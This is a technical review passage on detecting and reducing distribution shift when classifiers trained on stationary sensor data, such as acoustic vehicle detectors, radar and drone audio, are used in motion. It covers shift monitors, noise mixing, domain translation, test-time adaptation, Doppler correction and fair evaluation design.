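The method limits false alarms to a chosen rate, here 1%, but this limit applies to each check separately. If 100 checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%. Jang and colleagues accepted this because a limit on the whole run would make it harder to detect a shift that begins late.

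The proof also assumes that the examples are independent, but clips from a single drive aren't. Fifty clips from one street share its background noise. The second classifier can learn to recognise that street and raise an alarm, even if the street is no more unusual than those in the training data.

### A limit on false alarms over the whole period of use

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, avoid this problem by taking only one sample from each robot run. A neural network receives the new sample and one from the original data, in random order, and predicts which is more recent. Without a shift, the network is right half the time.

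The program keeps a score that starts at 1. Each correct prediction multiplies the score by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. These factors average 1, so without a shift the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting amount. Setting the alarm at a score of 100 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 1% over the whole period of use. The alarm takes at least thirteen runs to go off, because twelve correct predictions in a row still leave the score below 100.

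Luo and colleagues tested the monitor in a flight simulator, on an aircraft that used a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The monitor's original data came from mornings and afternoons, and the new images came from successively later times in the evening. The monitor detected the shift in all 100 trials, after 14 runs on average. An older method took 161 runs and missed the shift in 34 trials. In 300 trials without a shift, the new monitor gave two false alarms.

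The group also tested a robot that floated almost without friction on a granite table and used a camera to steer towards a docking target. After each run, the researchers covered more of the target with white strips. The alarm went off at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30.

Luo and colleagues intend their monitor for gradual changes and for decisions about later runs, not for emergencies within a run. When a car leaves its parking space, its condition changes at once rather than over thirty runs. If the car collected one sample per junction, it would pass at least thirteen junctions before the monitor raised an alarm, while a speedometer would show the movement immediately. A large fleet could get an alarm sooner because each vehicle supplies its own samples.

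### Harmless and harmful shift

An input monitor detects any difference from the training data, whether or not it causes errors. If the classifier was trained in a parked car, the monitor would probably raise an alarm on every drive, because tyre noise makes driving clips easy to distinguish from parked ones.

*Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) shows that data from two conditions can be easy to tell apart without a loss of classification accuracy. The study recorded drone sounds in Ukraine with microphones on towers 10 to 40 m high and portable ones about 1 m above the ground. None of the microphones travelled, so the two conditions differed in sensor and place. A network trained to identify the microphone type from background noise had an AUROC above 0.99 on the winter recordings used for validation. On the same recordings, the study's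 best single detector, trained on both microphone types, recognised small drones with an F1 score of 0.97.

The small drones occurred only in recordings from the ground microphones, so recognising the microphone could even help the detector. Labelling every ground recording "small drone" would have given an F1 of 0.82 on the validation data. The detector clearly did more than apply this rule, since its F1 on recordings from spring and from new combat locations was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the rule. On these recordings, the microphones had become much harder to tell apart in one version of the microphone test (AUROC 0.69), yet drone detection had become worse. How easily a network can separate two microphones therefore doesn't reliably indicate how accurate the detector is.

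#### Networks trained to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a monitor that takes the classification task into account. It trains new classifiers of the same type as the original to answer correctly on the training data but disagree with the original on the recent data. A new classifier can hardly do both if the recent data resemble the training data, but it can disagree freely if the training data don't determine the answers for the recent inputs.

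Correct answers on the training data take priority over disagreements on the recent examples. With 20 recent examples, each disagreement counts 1/21 as much as one correct training answer, so even 20 disagreements don't make up for one more training error. The program repeats the procedure 100 times with fresh examples from the training conditions to measure how much disagreement is normal. It raises an alarm if the recent examples produce more disagreement than 95% of these repetitions.

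Ginsberg and colleagues compared Detectron with other monitors on three data sets in which a change of source had lowered accuracy. The table gives the share of trials in which each monitor detected the shift, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The Detectron values are for a version that measures how undecided the group of classifiers is.

| Shift | Monitor | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
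| Tissue images from other hospitals | Detectron | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Old-or-new classifier | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Heart patients from other health systems | Detectron | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| | Old-or-new classifier | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object | Detectron | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| | Old-or-new classifier | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Detectron's advantage is largest for small samples, which would suit a car that collects one independent clip per junction. But Detectron detects that the training data don't determine the correct answers on new clips, not that the classifier's answers are wrong. For a network trained in a parked car, it would probably raise an alarm on any set of driving clips, even if the network classified them correctly. This is because a new network could output "no vehicle" whenever it detected tyre noise without making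 any more errors on the parked clips.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that Detectron has no guarantee against alarms on harmless shifts and needs the training data during use. Their method, D3M, learns a distribution of possible last layers for the network. During use, it draws many versions from this distribution and measures how strongly the most deviant one disagrees with the average answer. This requires no retraining and no stored training data, so it might run on a small onboard computer. They prove that D3M rarely reacts to harmless shifts, but only under assumptions about the shift. They tested it on medical data and photographs, not on moving sensors.

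*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) summarises another approach by Amoukou and colleagues (2024), who train a second model to estimate the classifier's errors. If the second model has also learned only from parked clips, it has to extrapolate to estimate errors on driving clips.

A monitor that has no labels must make such assumptions. The two problems that Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed can't be told apart without labels collected during use, so a monitor without them must give the same result for both, even if the classifier is right in one and wrong in the other.

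#### Measuring performance directly

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) replaces labels with a score for how badly each run went, which the robot measures itself. A drone's depth sensor can record how close it came to an obstacle, and a robot arm can check whether it is holding the object. Training provides an upper limit on the average score under familiar conditions, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score on new runs exceeds this limit by more than chance would explain. A change of lighting that doesn't affect the drone's flight causes no alarm. In tests with a robot arm and with a drone in wind and among obstacles, a handful of runs was enough to detect a shift.

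A car at a junction could similarly check its classifier's outputs, because within seconds it becomes clear whether a vehicle was coming. Suppose a classifier gives false alarms at 20% of empty junctions under familiar conditions. The chance of false alarms at three empty junctions in a row is then only 0.8%, so this monitor needs far fewer junctions than one that counts outputs. The car would need cameras covering both sides, not just a forward-facing one like the Prius's.

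The drawback of monitoring performance is that the monitor can react only after performance falls. Luo and colleagues give the example of a bolt that slowly loosens and then suddenly falls out. Their monitor therefore reacts to any shift, and they accept alarms about changes that have not yet caused harm.

### Confidence and novelty scores

A classifier's low confidence might help detect shift in a single input, but an early test with car radar was discouraging. In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) drove a radar through two scenes containing seven kinds of object, such as bicycles and stop signs, and trained networks on data from one scene. The radar moved in both scenes, so the test covers a new scene, different driving patterns and some new objects, but not a change from a stationary sensor to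 a moving one.

| | New drives through the training scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.7% | 59.4% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| The same after recalibration | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, but the networks were as confident in their wrong answers as before. Recalibration, which adjusts the confidences to match the accuracy on held-out data, lowered them considerably. But the held-out data came from the training scene, and the recalibrated networks were still overconfident in the new scene.

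Scheiner, Appenrodt and colleagues (2019), in *Radar-based Road User Classification and Novelty Detection with Recurrent Neural Network Ensembles*, tried to detect kinds of road user that were absent from training, including wheelchair users, scooters and dogs. Their system had one classifier for each known class and output "unknown" if none of them gave a confidence of at least 0.55. It detected 29% of the new road users, while the average F1 score for the known classes fell from 91.5% to 90.8%. It classified most of the new road users it missed as pedestrians or groups of pedestrians.

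#### Why random splits are misleading

Engineers use held-out data to set the alarm threshold, so the way they split the data matters. Patel and colleagues warn against randomly splitting the frames of one drive. Radar frames recorded milliseconds apart in a static scene are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training frames into the test set, and the classifier can score well by memorising the scene. With a random 20% test split, about 96% of test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set.

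A monitor calibrated on such frames also compares new drives with near-copies of the training data, so it may raise an alarm on every ordinary drive. Patel and colleagues kept whole drives together. Vilhurin and colleagues cut continuous sound recordings into nine-second clips and kept the clips from each recording together. Keeping drives together prevents near-copies, but measuring how well the classifier generalises to a new place requires a test in one.

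#### Results from 2026

Newer methods that score single inputs are still weak at detecting shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) studied monitors for drones. The researchers trained a network on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six methods that scored each picture separately had an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77 for distinguishing the new pictures from the old. Tests on groups of 16 to 64 pictures generally detected the shift more reliably, and one was consistently good even with 16. But a drone has to collect those pictures first, which can take longer than the few milliseconds it has to avoid an obstacle. The two collections also differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of motion.

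A monitor can improve by learning from the outcomes of earlier runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes such a monitor for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. Given one failed run and one successful run, it assigned the higher risk to the failed one in 85.0% of pairs, compared with 75.5% for a monitor that stopped learning before deployment. The two performed equally well immediately after a change in conditions, and the learning monitor did better only as outcomes arrived. It therefore offers little extra protection in the first minutes after a parked robot starts moving.

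*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends the gambling approach. Its monitor continually updates which kind of change it looks for, and it detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level. The experiments used data from generative AI systems, so it is still unclear how useful the monitor is for sensor recordings.

### What to do after an alarm

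The mildest response is for the classifier to abstain, or give no answer. A junction warning system must then tell the driver that it is off, because drivers will take silence to mean that the road is clear. If the speedometer triggers abstention on every drive, the system is useless in motion.

Slowing down or stopping can remove the cause of the alarm. A car that parks as the Prius did returns to the conditions of the stationary training data, apart from any change of place or weather. A robot with slow gas sensors can wait beside a suspected source. A drone can't silence its propellers in flight, so it needs a different fallback. Farid and colleagues suggest flying more cautiously or ending the mission.

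If the engineer has also trained a classifier on driving clips, the system can switch to it when the car moves. The speedometer is a good trigger because it is fast and doesn't depend on either classifier's outputs. The second classifier still needs its own monitor. Mattar's driving networks scored only 0.680 on driving clips, so switching to them would have improved the warning system but not made it reliable.

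An alarm based on inputs or outputs doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen, but labelled clips can. The car can save the clips recorded around the time of the alarm, with video that shows whether a vehicle appeared. With 25 independent labelled clips, the standard error of the measured accuracy is up to 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a moderate decline. With 400 clips, it is at most 2.5 points. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats an alarm about excessive errors as a reason to consider stopping deployment and retraining the model. The engineer can use the same labelled clips for retraining.

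## Reducing the shift

The most direct way to reduce the shift is to train on labelled clips from a moving sensor, which add the missing conditions to the training data. However, engineers hoped to avoid recording these clips. Other remedies need only a few labelled drives, noise from an empty road, unlabelled recordings made during use, or a formula for the effect of motion. Remedies that use less data from a moving sensor depend more on an assumption about what motion changes.

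### Recording in motion

Training data for a moving sensor should include both classes across combinations of speed and position. For the slow gas sensors, samples from a few speeds within the robot's range were probably enough. Tyre and wind noise keep rising as a car speeds up, so recordings from a car should extend to the highest speed at which the classifier will be used. They should also include positions where a warning is useful, which the Delft group's driving clips mostly lacked.

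The training data must include clips of empty streets at every driving speed. If the drivers recorded approaching vehicles at 30 km/h and empty streets at 10 km/h, a classifier could predict the label from the recording car's tyre noise.

The recordings for AcousticBEV largely avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues collected 2,117 samples from a parked car and 2,863 from the same car at 10, 30 and 50 km/h, each a tenth of a second long. No other vehicle was moving within about 30 m in 28% of the parked samples and in 21% to 24% of the samples at each driving speed, so speed is a poor predictor of the label.

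Their network has to locate vehicles, not just detect them. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 5° and 5 m of the vehicle's true position. The group trained one version with the car's speed as an extra input and one without it, both on parked and driving samples together.

| Car's speed | Test scenes | F1 without speed input | F1 with speed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 13 | 47.4% | 47.5% |
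| 10 km/h | 2 | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| 30 km/h | 5 | 39.4% | 43.1% |
| 50 km/h | 4 | 35.8% | 36.7% |
| All | 24 | 44.7% | 46.0% |

The network still locates some vehicles at 50 km/h, but clearly performs worse than when parked. The high score at 10 km/h comes from two scenes of a few seconds each, so it is not evidence that slow driving helps. Because Liu and colleagues did not test a network trained only on the parked samples, the table can't show how much the driving samples contributed. The recordings lack narrow T-junctions, so they don't cover the blind corners of the Delft experiments.

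To use the speed input, the program multiplies the numbers that describe the sound by one value and adds another, and the network learns during training how both values should depend on speed. The speed input raised the score over all scenes by 1.3 percentage points, but scores varied by one to two points between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. Two other ways of supplying the speed gave 43.2% and 43.5%, less than with no speed input. Speed therefore helps modestly at best once the training data cover the speeds, and parked clips alone can't train a network to use it, as the theory showed.

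#### Labels from another sensor

A camera or lidar on the same car can supply labels for the microphones. Liu (2025), in *SonicVision*, an earlier Delft thesis with a similar microphone array, used a lidar detector for this:

1. The detector finds the road users in each lidar scan.
2. A program removes those that make little sound, such as parked cars and pedestrians, and those too far away to hear.
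3. The remaining positions become the labels for the sound recorded at the same moment.
4. A person corrects the detector's mistakes.

The corrections took nearly 20 hours, or about 4.5 seconds for each of the 16,000 samples from public roads. Labeling each sample from scratch would take much longer.

Liu trained the network on recordings from a parked car, then trained it further on recordings from the moving car. The resulting network located 83.2% of vehicles to within 10° and 5 m with the car parked, 81.2% at 10 km/h, 77.8% at 30 km/h and 63.1% at 50 km/h. Liu attributes most of the drop at 50 km/h to wind noise. Liu gives no score from before the further training, so the benefit of the driving data is unknown. The test set was also easy. On harder recordings from a parked car, accuracy was 67.4%, so changing the test set made about as much difference as going from 0 to 50 km/h.

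Labels generated from lidar contain the lidar detector's errors. In some of Liu's recordings, the microphones picked up a vehicle before the lidar detector did. Without correction, those moments would be labelled "no vehicle", and training would penalise the network for a correct answer. Lidar can't detect a vehicle behind a corner, but once the vehicle comes out, a program can label the preceding seconds of sound, much as the Delft group did with video. This method misses vehicles that turn off or stop before they reach the corner.

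### Translating parked clips into driving clips

An engineer who has many labelled parked clips but only a few labelled driving clips might be able to use a network to turn parked clips into more labelled driving clips. Mattar tried this with cycle-consistent translation, an image-processing method that trains four networks together.

A generator network turns a parked clip into an artificial driving clip. A discriminator network learns to tell artificial driving clips from real ones, and training uses its output to improve the generator. A second generator and discriminator do the same in the opposite direction. Training also requires that a clip translated from parked to driving and back match the original. Without this requirement, the generator could turn each parked clip into a realistic but unrelated driving clip, and the vehicle could disappear from a clip still labeled as containing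 it.

The method works badly with few driving clips because the discriminator can memorise them, and its output then gives the generator little guidance. Augmented cyclic adversarial learning (ACAL), the version that Mattar chose, therefore adds a classifier for each condition. The translated clip and the clip translated back must both get the right label from the classifiers, but the clip translated back no longer has to match the original exactly.

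Mattar first tested the program on digits, with 73,257 photographs of house numbers as the plentiful data and ten handwritten examples of each digit as the scarce data. The scores measure accuracy on handwritten digits.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| House numbers only | 0.644 |
| 100 handwritten digits only | 0.778 |
| Both, without translation | 0.756 |
| Both, with cycle-consistent translation | 0.468 |
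| Both, with ACAL | 0.894 |

ACAL was a clear success here. Ordinary cycle-consistent translation did worse than no translation, probably because it changed some digits into others.

The gain almost disappeared on the Delft recordings. Mattar divided the driving clips into ten parts in the same way as before and compared ACAL with a network trained on driving clips alone. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.696 with ACAL and 0.680 without it. Accuracy improved in five of the ten rounds and got worse in the other five, with changes from −0.095 to +0.164. The mean gain of 0.016 has a standard error of about 0.025, calculated from the ten differences, so it could easily be due to chance. Of all 440 driving clips, the adapted networks classified 319 correctly and the others 311.

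Both networks in this comparison were trained with labelled driving clips, so the trial did not test whether ACAL can help a network that has only parked clips. Labelled driving clips alone account for 0.178 of the 0.194 difference between ACAL (0.696) and the parked-only networks (0.502). Mattar also does not report a network trained on parked and driving sound together without translation, so it is unclear whether the generators added anything beyond the benefit of the extra clips.

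Mattar suspected that there were too few recordings. The original ACAL work used 5.4 hours of sound, whereas the parked clips totaled only 0.29 hours. Mattar also turned some artificial spectrograms back into sound and listened to them. They had the low rumble of the moving Prius but not its high-pitched engine noise, and it was hard to tell a hidden vehicle from an empty street. The two are also hard to tell apart in the real driving clips, so better generators might not have helped much with hidden vehicles, because they would have produced more clips in which the Prius drowns out the other car.

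Adjusting the settings was also difficult. Parked and driving spectrograms look alike, so a bad artificial spectrogram is harder to spot than a bad artificial digit, and converting the spectrograms to sound after every change was too slow.

### Adding ego-noise to parked clips

Noise mixing doesn't require other vehicles in the driving recordings. An engineer records sound while driving along empty roads at several speeds, cuts the recordings into clips and mixes them into the labelled clips recorded while parked. The tutorial *Sound Event Detection* (2021) lists adding background noise at various levels as a common way to extend a training set. The program has to add the waveforms, because adding two logarithmic spectrograms would multiply the strengths of the sounds.

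The engineer must add tyre noise to both classes at the same rate. Suppose there are 100 parked clips with a vehicle and 100 without. If the engineer adds tyre noise to 50 of the vehicle clips and none of the empty ones, every clip with tyre noise contains a vehicle. A network can then reduce its training error by treating tyre noise as a sign of a vehicle, and it will give a warning on every drive, as Mattar's parked networks did. Adding the noise only to empty clips would teach the opposite rule, and the system would give no warnings on drives. With noise in 50 clips of each class, half of the noisy clips contain a vehicle, so tyre noise no longer predicts the label.

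The level of the added noise can also become a false cue. An engineer might want every vehicle to be 10 dB quieter than the noise, and so add noise at 70 dB to a vehicle at 60 dB, and at 60 dB to one at 50 dB. Empty clips have no vehicle to set the level by. If they all get noise at 65 dB, the classifier can learn that this level means a clip is empty. Drawing the noise level at random from the same range for both classes avoids this.

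#### A measured gain with birds

*Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals* (Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues, 2018) measures the effect of mixing on classifiers trained to recognise individual birds by their song. Each bird sang in its own territory, so the background sound was a clue to its identity. For chiffchaffs recorded within one breeding season, the classifier could partly identify the bird from clips in which it was silent, with an AUROC of nearly 0.70.

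The researchers then mixed every training clip with background sound from the territory of each of the other birds, so each background now occurred with all 13 birds' labels. To test this, they added the wrong territory's background to the test clips and measured how much the classifier's outputs changed. In their statistical model, training on mixed clips reduced this change by about 58%. It also improved recognition of the birds, but the evidence for that is much weaker (p = 0.048).

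The microphones in this study were stationary, and the birds were loud compared with the background. The experiment therefore supports mixing as a way to stop a classifier from relying on false cues, but it doesn't show that a classifier can learn to detect a quiet vehicle under loud tyre noise.

#### Simulated and real drone noise

In *Real-Validated UAV Audition Under Rotor Ego-Noise for Low-False-Alarm Human Detection*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested noise mixing at much higher noise levels, for a drone meant to detect people by their speech, cries or coughs. Their program mixed drone recordings with human sounds 5 to 55 dB quieter, and made equal numbers of clips with and without a person. It varied the level of the human sound, not the drone noise, which avoids the false cue described above. Drone noise was present in all clips with a person and 90% of those without, so it was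 almost useless for predicting the label.

The group then tested the networks on real recordings from DroneAudioset, leaving out human sounds too faint to hear. Those recordings contain real ego-noise, but the drone wasn't travelling. A network trained from scratch on the mixtures had an AUROC of 0.743 on new mixtures and 0.536 on the real recordings. The 95% confidence interval for the real score, 0.394 to 0.682, includes the chance level of 0.5. Mixing noise into both classes was not enough for this network. Wei and colleagues trained no network without drone noise, so their experiment can't show whether mixing helped at all.

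Networks pretrained on large collections of other sounds did much better. The group left these networks unchanged and trained only a small added part, in some versions about 1% of all parameters, on the mixtures. Recall in the table is the share of windows with an audible person that the network detects when it gives false alarms in 5% of the windows without one.

| Network | AUROC, mixtures | AUROC, real drones | Recall, real drones |
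|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.743 | 0.536 | 15% |
| AST, pretrained | 0.649 | 0.721 | 18% |
| BEATs, pretrained | 0.741 | 0.755 | 50% |
| BEATs with small added layers | 0.831 | 0.763 | 48% |
| The same, with propeller data as extra input | 0.831 | 0.776 | 51% |
| Version chosen for the final test | 0.751 | 0.753 | 56% |

On the mixtures, AST ranked below the network trained from scratch, but it did better on real motion. A good score on simulated motion is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle real motion.

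Pretraining probably helps because the networks have already learned to recognise voices against many kinds of background, and the small added part has little capacity to learn the peculiarities of the mixtures. The final version is still far from usable, as it missed 44% of the audible windows. A new four-second window started every second, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 180 false windows in an hour without people.

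It would take little effort to mix sound from the empty Delft drives into the parked clips of both classes and train a network on the result. If that network did as well on other drives as one trained on driving clips, ego-noise would be the main cause of the shift. If it still did no better than chance, the microphone's changing position would be a more likely cause, because mixing adds the noise of driving but not the movement of the microphone.

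### Removing the noise

Noise cancellation, the reverse of mixing, makes driving clips more like parked ones. A reference microphone near the engine or a wheel records mostly ego-noise, and a program continually estimates how that noise sounds at the roof microphone and subtracts it. This fails for wind because turbulence arises separately at each microphone, so the reference doesn't capture the wind noise at the roof. Liu suggests a partly enclosed housing for the microphones instead. An array can also favour sound from certain directions, and Mattar proposes pointing it at the reflecting walls and away from the Prius's engine and tyres.

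The earlier decibel example shows why cancellation may not be enough. Ego-noise of 65 dB left a difference of only 0.4 dB between clips with and without a target. Suppose cancellation lowers the noise to 55 dB. The total is then 56.2 dB without a target and 58.7 dB with one, a difference of about 2.5 dB. If the readings fluctuate as before, the lowest possible error rate falls from 32% to about 0.2%. But the classifier trained on parked clips has its threshold at 53 dB, so it still outputs "target" for every clip. Because the shift remains, the classifier needs a new threshold or new training.

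On drones, the noise that must be removed varies with propeller speed. Wei and colleagues' program estimates the base frequency of the propellers in each clip and locates its first eight multiples, so it can follow changes that a fixed filter cannot. They gave their network a summary of this pattern as an extra input. AUROC on the real recordings rose from 0.763 to 0.776, a difference well within the uncertainty.

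### Adjusting the classifier during use

Test-time adaptation changes a classifier while it is in use, with the incoming data and no labels. An early example comes from sensors worn on the body, which can slip or end up in a slightly different place each day. Chavarriaga, Bayati and Millán, in *Unsupervised adaptation for acceleration-based activity recognition*, assume that such a displacement adds the same offset θ to the features of every class:

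new features = old features + θ

The classifier has learned the average and spread of each class in training. For every new example, the program

1. subtracts its current estimate of θ, which starts at zero;
2. calculates the probability of each class and outputs the most likely one;
3. moves θ in the direction that brings the example closer to the averages of the likely classes, unless the change is too small to matter.

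In one experiment, a person made five gestures, such as drawing a circle or a square in the air, with six accelerometers on the lower arm. The researchers trained the classifier on one accelerometer and tested it on another to simulate a displaced sensor. Between neighbouring positions, adaptation raised accuracy by about 20%. Importance weighting hardly helped, although it had access to the whole test set in advance. When the researchers rotated the signals artificially, the unadapted classifier's accuracy fell to chance at about 15°, while the adapted one lost much less accuracy.

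The method made no significant difference in a fitness exercise with sensors on the leg, where the unadapted classifier already worked fairly well under small displacements. It worked poorly for large rotations. In recordings of household activities, when the rotation was more than 40°, the estimated offset kept growing after about 50 examples. A rotation mixes the sensor's three axes, which a single offset cannot undo.

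These experiments test a change of position, not a change from still to moving, because the sensors moved with the body in both training and use. The decibel example suggests that a common offset is a poor model of ego-noise. Driving raises the level of empty clips by 15.1 dB, from 50.0 to 65.1, but that of target clips by only 9.3 dB, from 56.2 to 65.5. All driving clips therefore lie close to 65.3 dB. With θ starting at zero, they are nearest to the target class, so the program moves θ to about 9. Every driving clip then looks like a typical target clip, and the classifier labels them all "target", as it did without adaptation.

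The program would be better suited to a change that affects all classes equally, such as a different microphone gain. Even then, it needs examples of several classes. If a recording that is 6.2 dB too loud comes from an empty street, its clips look exactly like clips of a target recorded by a parked sensor, so there is no basis for changing θ.

### Subtracting the Doppler shift

A physical correction requires no driving examples for the classifier, provided that the formula is right and the sensor's motion is known. Such corrections include dividing event positions by time and aligning video frames. The formula is particularly simple for radar, which can also measure its own motion.

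Suppose the radar moves forwards at speed v_x and to the left at speed v_y. A still object at an angle α to the left of straight ahead then approaches at

c = v_x cos α + v_y sin α

The radar measures c and α for each detection. Two still objects in different directions are enough to solve for v_x and v_y. With more objects, the program chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between the measured and calculated c (least squares).

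The squares give moving objects a strong influence. In the example below, the car drives straight ahead at 4.2 m/s (15 km/h).

| Detection | Angle | Measured approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0° | 4.2 m/s |
| Wall | 60° left | 2.1 m/s |
| Wall | 60° right | 2.1 m/s |
| Pedestrian walking towards the car | 0° | 5.6 m/s |

The three walls alone give v_x = 4.2 m/s. With the pedestrian included, least squares gives 4.8 m/s. After correcting with 4.8 m/s, the wall ahead seems to recede at about 0.6 m/s, and the pedestrian seems to walk at 0.8 m/s instead of 1.4 m/s.

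To estimate the car's speed, the program must ignore moving objects, but it needs that speed to recognise them. *DeepEgo* (Zhu, Yarovoy and Fioranelli, 2023) solves this with a neural network that gives each detection a weight, ideally 1 for still objects and 0 for everything else. Weighted least squares then gives the speed. *Redefining Radar Segmentation*, by Zhu and colleagues, adds a step that uses the estimated speed to recalculate the weights, so that a wall the network weighted too low can still be counted as stationary. Older methods look for the motion that fits the most detections, which can give the wrong speed if a passing lorry fills most of the radar's view.

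The correction requires only the speed of the radar. Working out the motion of the whole car requires a further assumption, because a car can move forwards, slide sideways and turn, but one radar measures only two speeds. *DeepEgo* assumes that the car doesn't slide sideways, which is reasonable on a dry road but not in a skid.

#### The errors that remain

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on more than 70 km of real driving. The typical error in the car's forward speed was about 0.4 cm/s for the better of the two forward-facing radars and 2 cm/s for one facing sideways. In calculating these figures, they counted very large errors as 50 cm/s to limit their influence.

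An error of 2 cm/s in the car's speed is negligible for recognising a pedestrian, but each correction also depends on the angle of the individual detection. As calculated earlier, an angle error of 3° leaves a false speed of 0.7 m/s for an object at 70° when the car drives at 50 km/h, which is more than thirty times the error in the car's own speed. Angle errors partly cancel when the program estimates the car's speed from many still objects, but they remain in full when it corrects a single object.

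Height causes another error. The radars in these recordings measure the angle to the left or right but not upwards. The top of a tree 10 m ahead and 5 m above the radar lies 27° above the horizontal, so it approaches at 89% of the car's speed. At 50 km/h, the correction for the car's motion is therefore 1.5 m/s too large, and the treetop seems to move away at walking pace. Zhu and colleagues show a scene in which their program classifies treetops as false detections because of this error.

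The formula also assumes constant speed during a measurement, which is not true when the car brakes or accelerates. Some detections appear where there is no object, for example when a signal bounces off a second surface before reaching the radar. Subtracting the car's motion from these detections does not give a meaningful result.

Even where the formula is known, a network can be trained on driving data instead. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on uncorrected measurements to separate moving objects from still ones. With the better forward-facing radar, it missed 7.6% of the moving objects, and 6.4% of the objects it reported were false. They left out recordings in which the car hardly moved, so the result doesn't show how a network trained in a parked car would perform.

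### Testing a remedy

The tests of ACAL and of noise mixing were hard to interpret because they lacked important comparisons. A fair test needs at least four scores, all from places not included in the training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Parked data | Parked data | Skill in a new place without motion |
| Parked data | Driving data | Transfer test without the remedy (B) |
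| Parked data with the remedy | Driving data | Transfer test with the remedy (R) |
| Driving data | Driving data | Moving-data baseline (C) |

The share of the shift that the remedy removes is

(R − B) ÷ (C − B)

If B is 0.50, R is 0.62 and C is 0.68, the remedy has removed two thirds of the loss due to the shift. This ratio is unreliable when C is close to B. At the more open Delft junctions, where B was 0.500 and C was 0.572, a chance difference of 0.04 would look like a remedy that removed about half the loss. If the remedy uses labelled driving clips, the trial also needs a model trained on the same clips without the remedy.

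All recordings from the same drive or place, including recordings of noise, must stay on the same side of the train-test split. If an engineer mixes noise from a test drive into the training clips, the network may recognise that drive's background. Liu and colleagues divided their recordings into scenes of five to nine seconds and kept each scene on one side, but that alone doesn't prevent two scenes from the same street from ending up on opposite sides.

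Scores should include the errors in both classes and be separate for each speed, since an average over speeds can hide a failure at the highest one. The number of drives matters more than the number of clips. With 20 vehicle drives and 20 empty drives at one speed, and 80% of each classified correctly, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is about 6 percentage points. Reducing it to below 3 points takes about 100 drives of each kind.

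Cutting the drives into more clips doesn't make the test results more certain. Wei and colleagues had 1,711 test windows with an audible person, but their real test set contained only 58 recordings. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly sampling whole recordings at random, and got an interval of 0.635 to 0.863 for an AUROC of 0.763. Liu and colleagues did the same with their 24 test scenes and got an interval of 41.9% to 50.2% for their F1 of 46.0%.

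Engineers also have to choose between versions of a remedy without using the test recordings. Wei and colleagues set aside 40% of the real recordings for this and fixed the selection rule in advance. A version they had rejected then did better on the test recordings than the chosen one, with an AUROC of 0.798 against 0.753, but they kept their original choice. Switching after the test would have made a chance difference look like an improvement.
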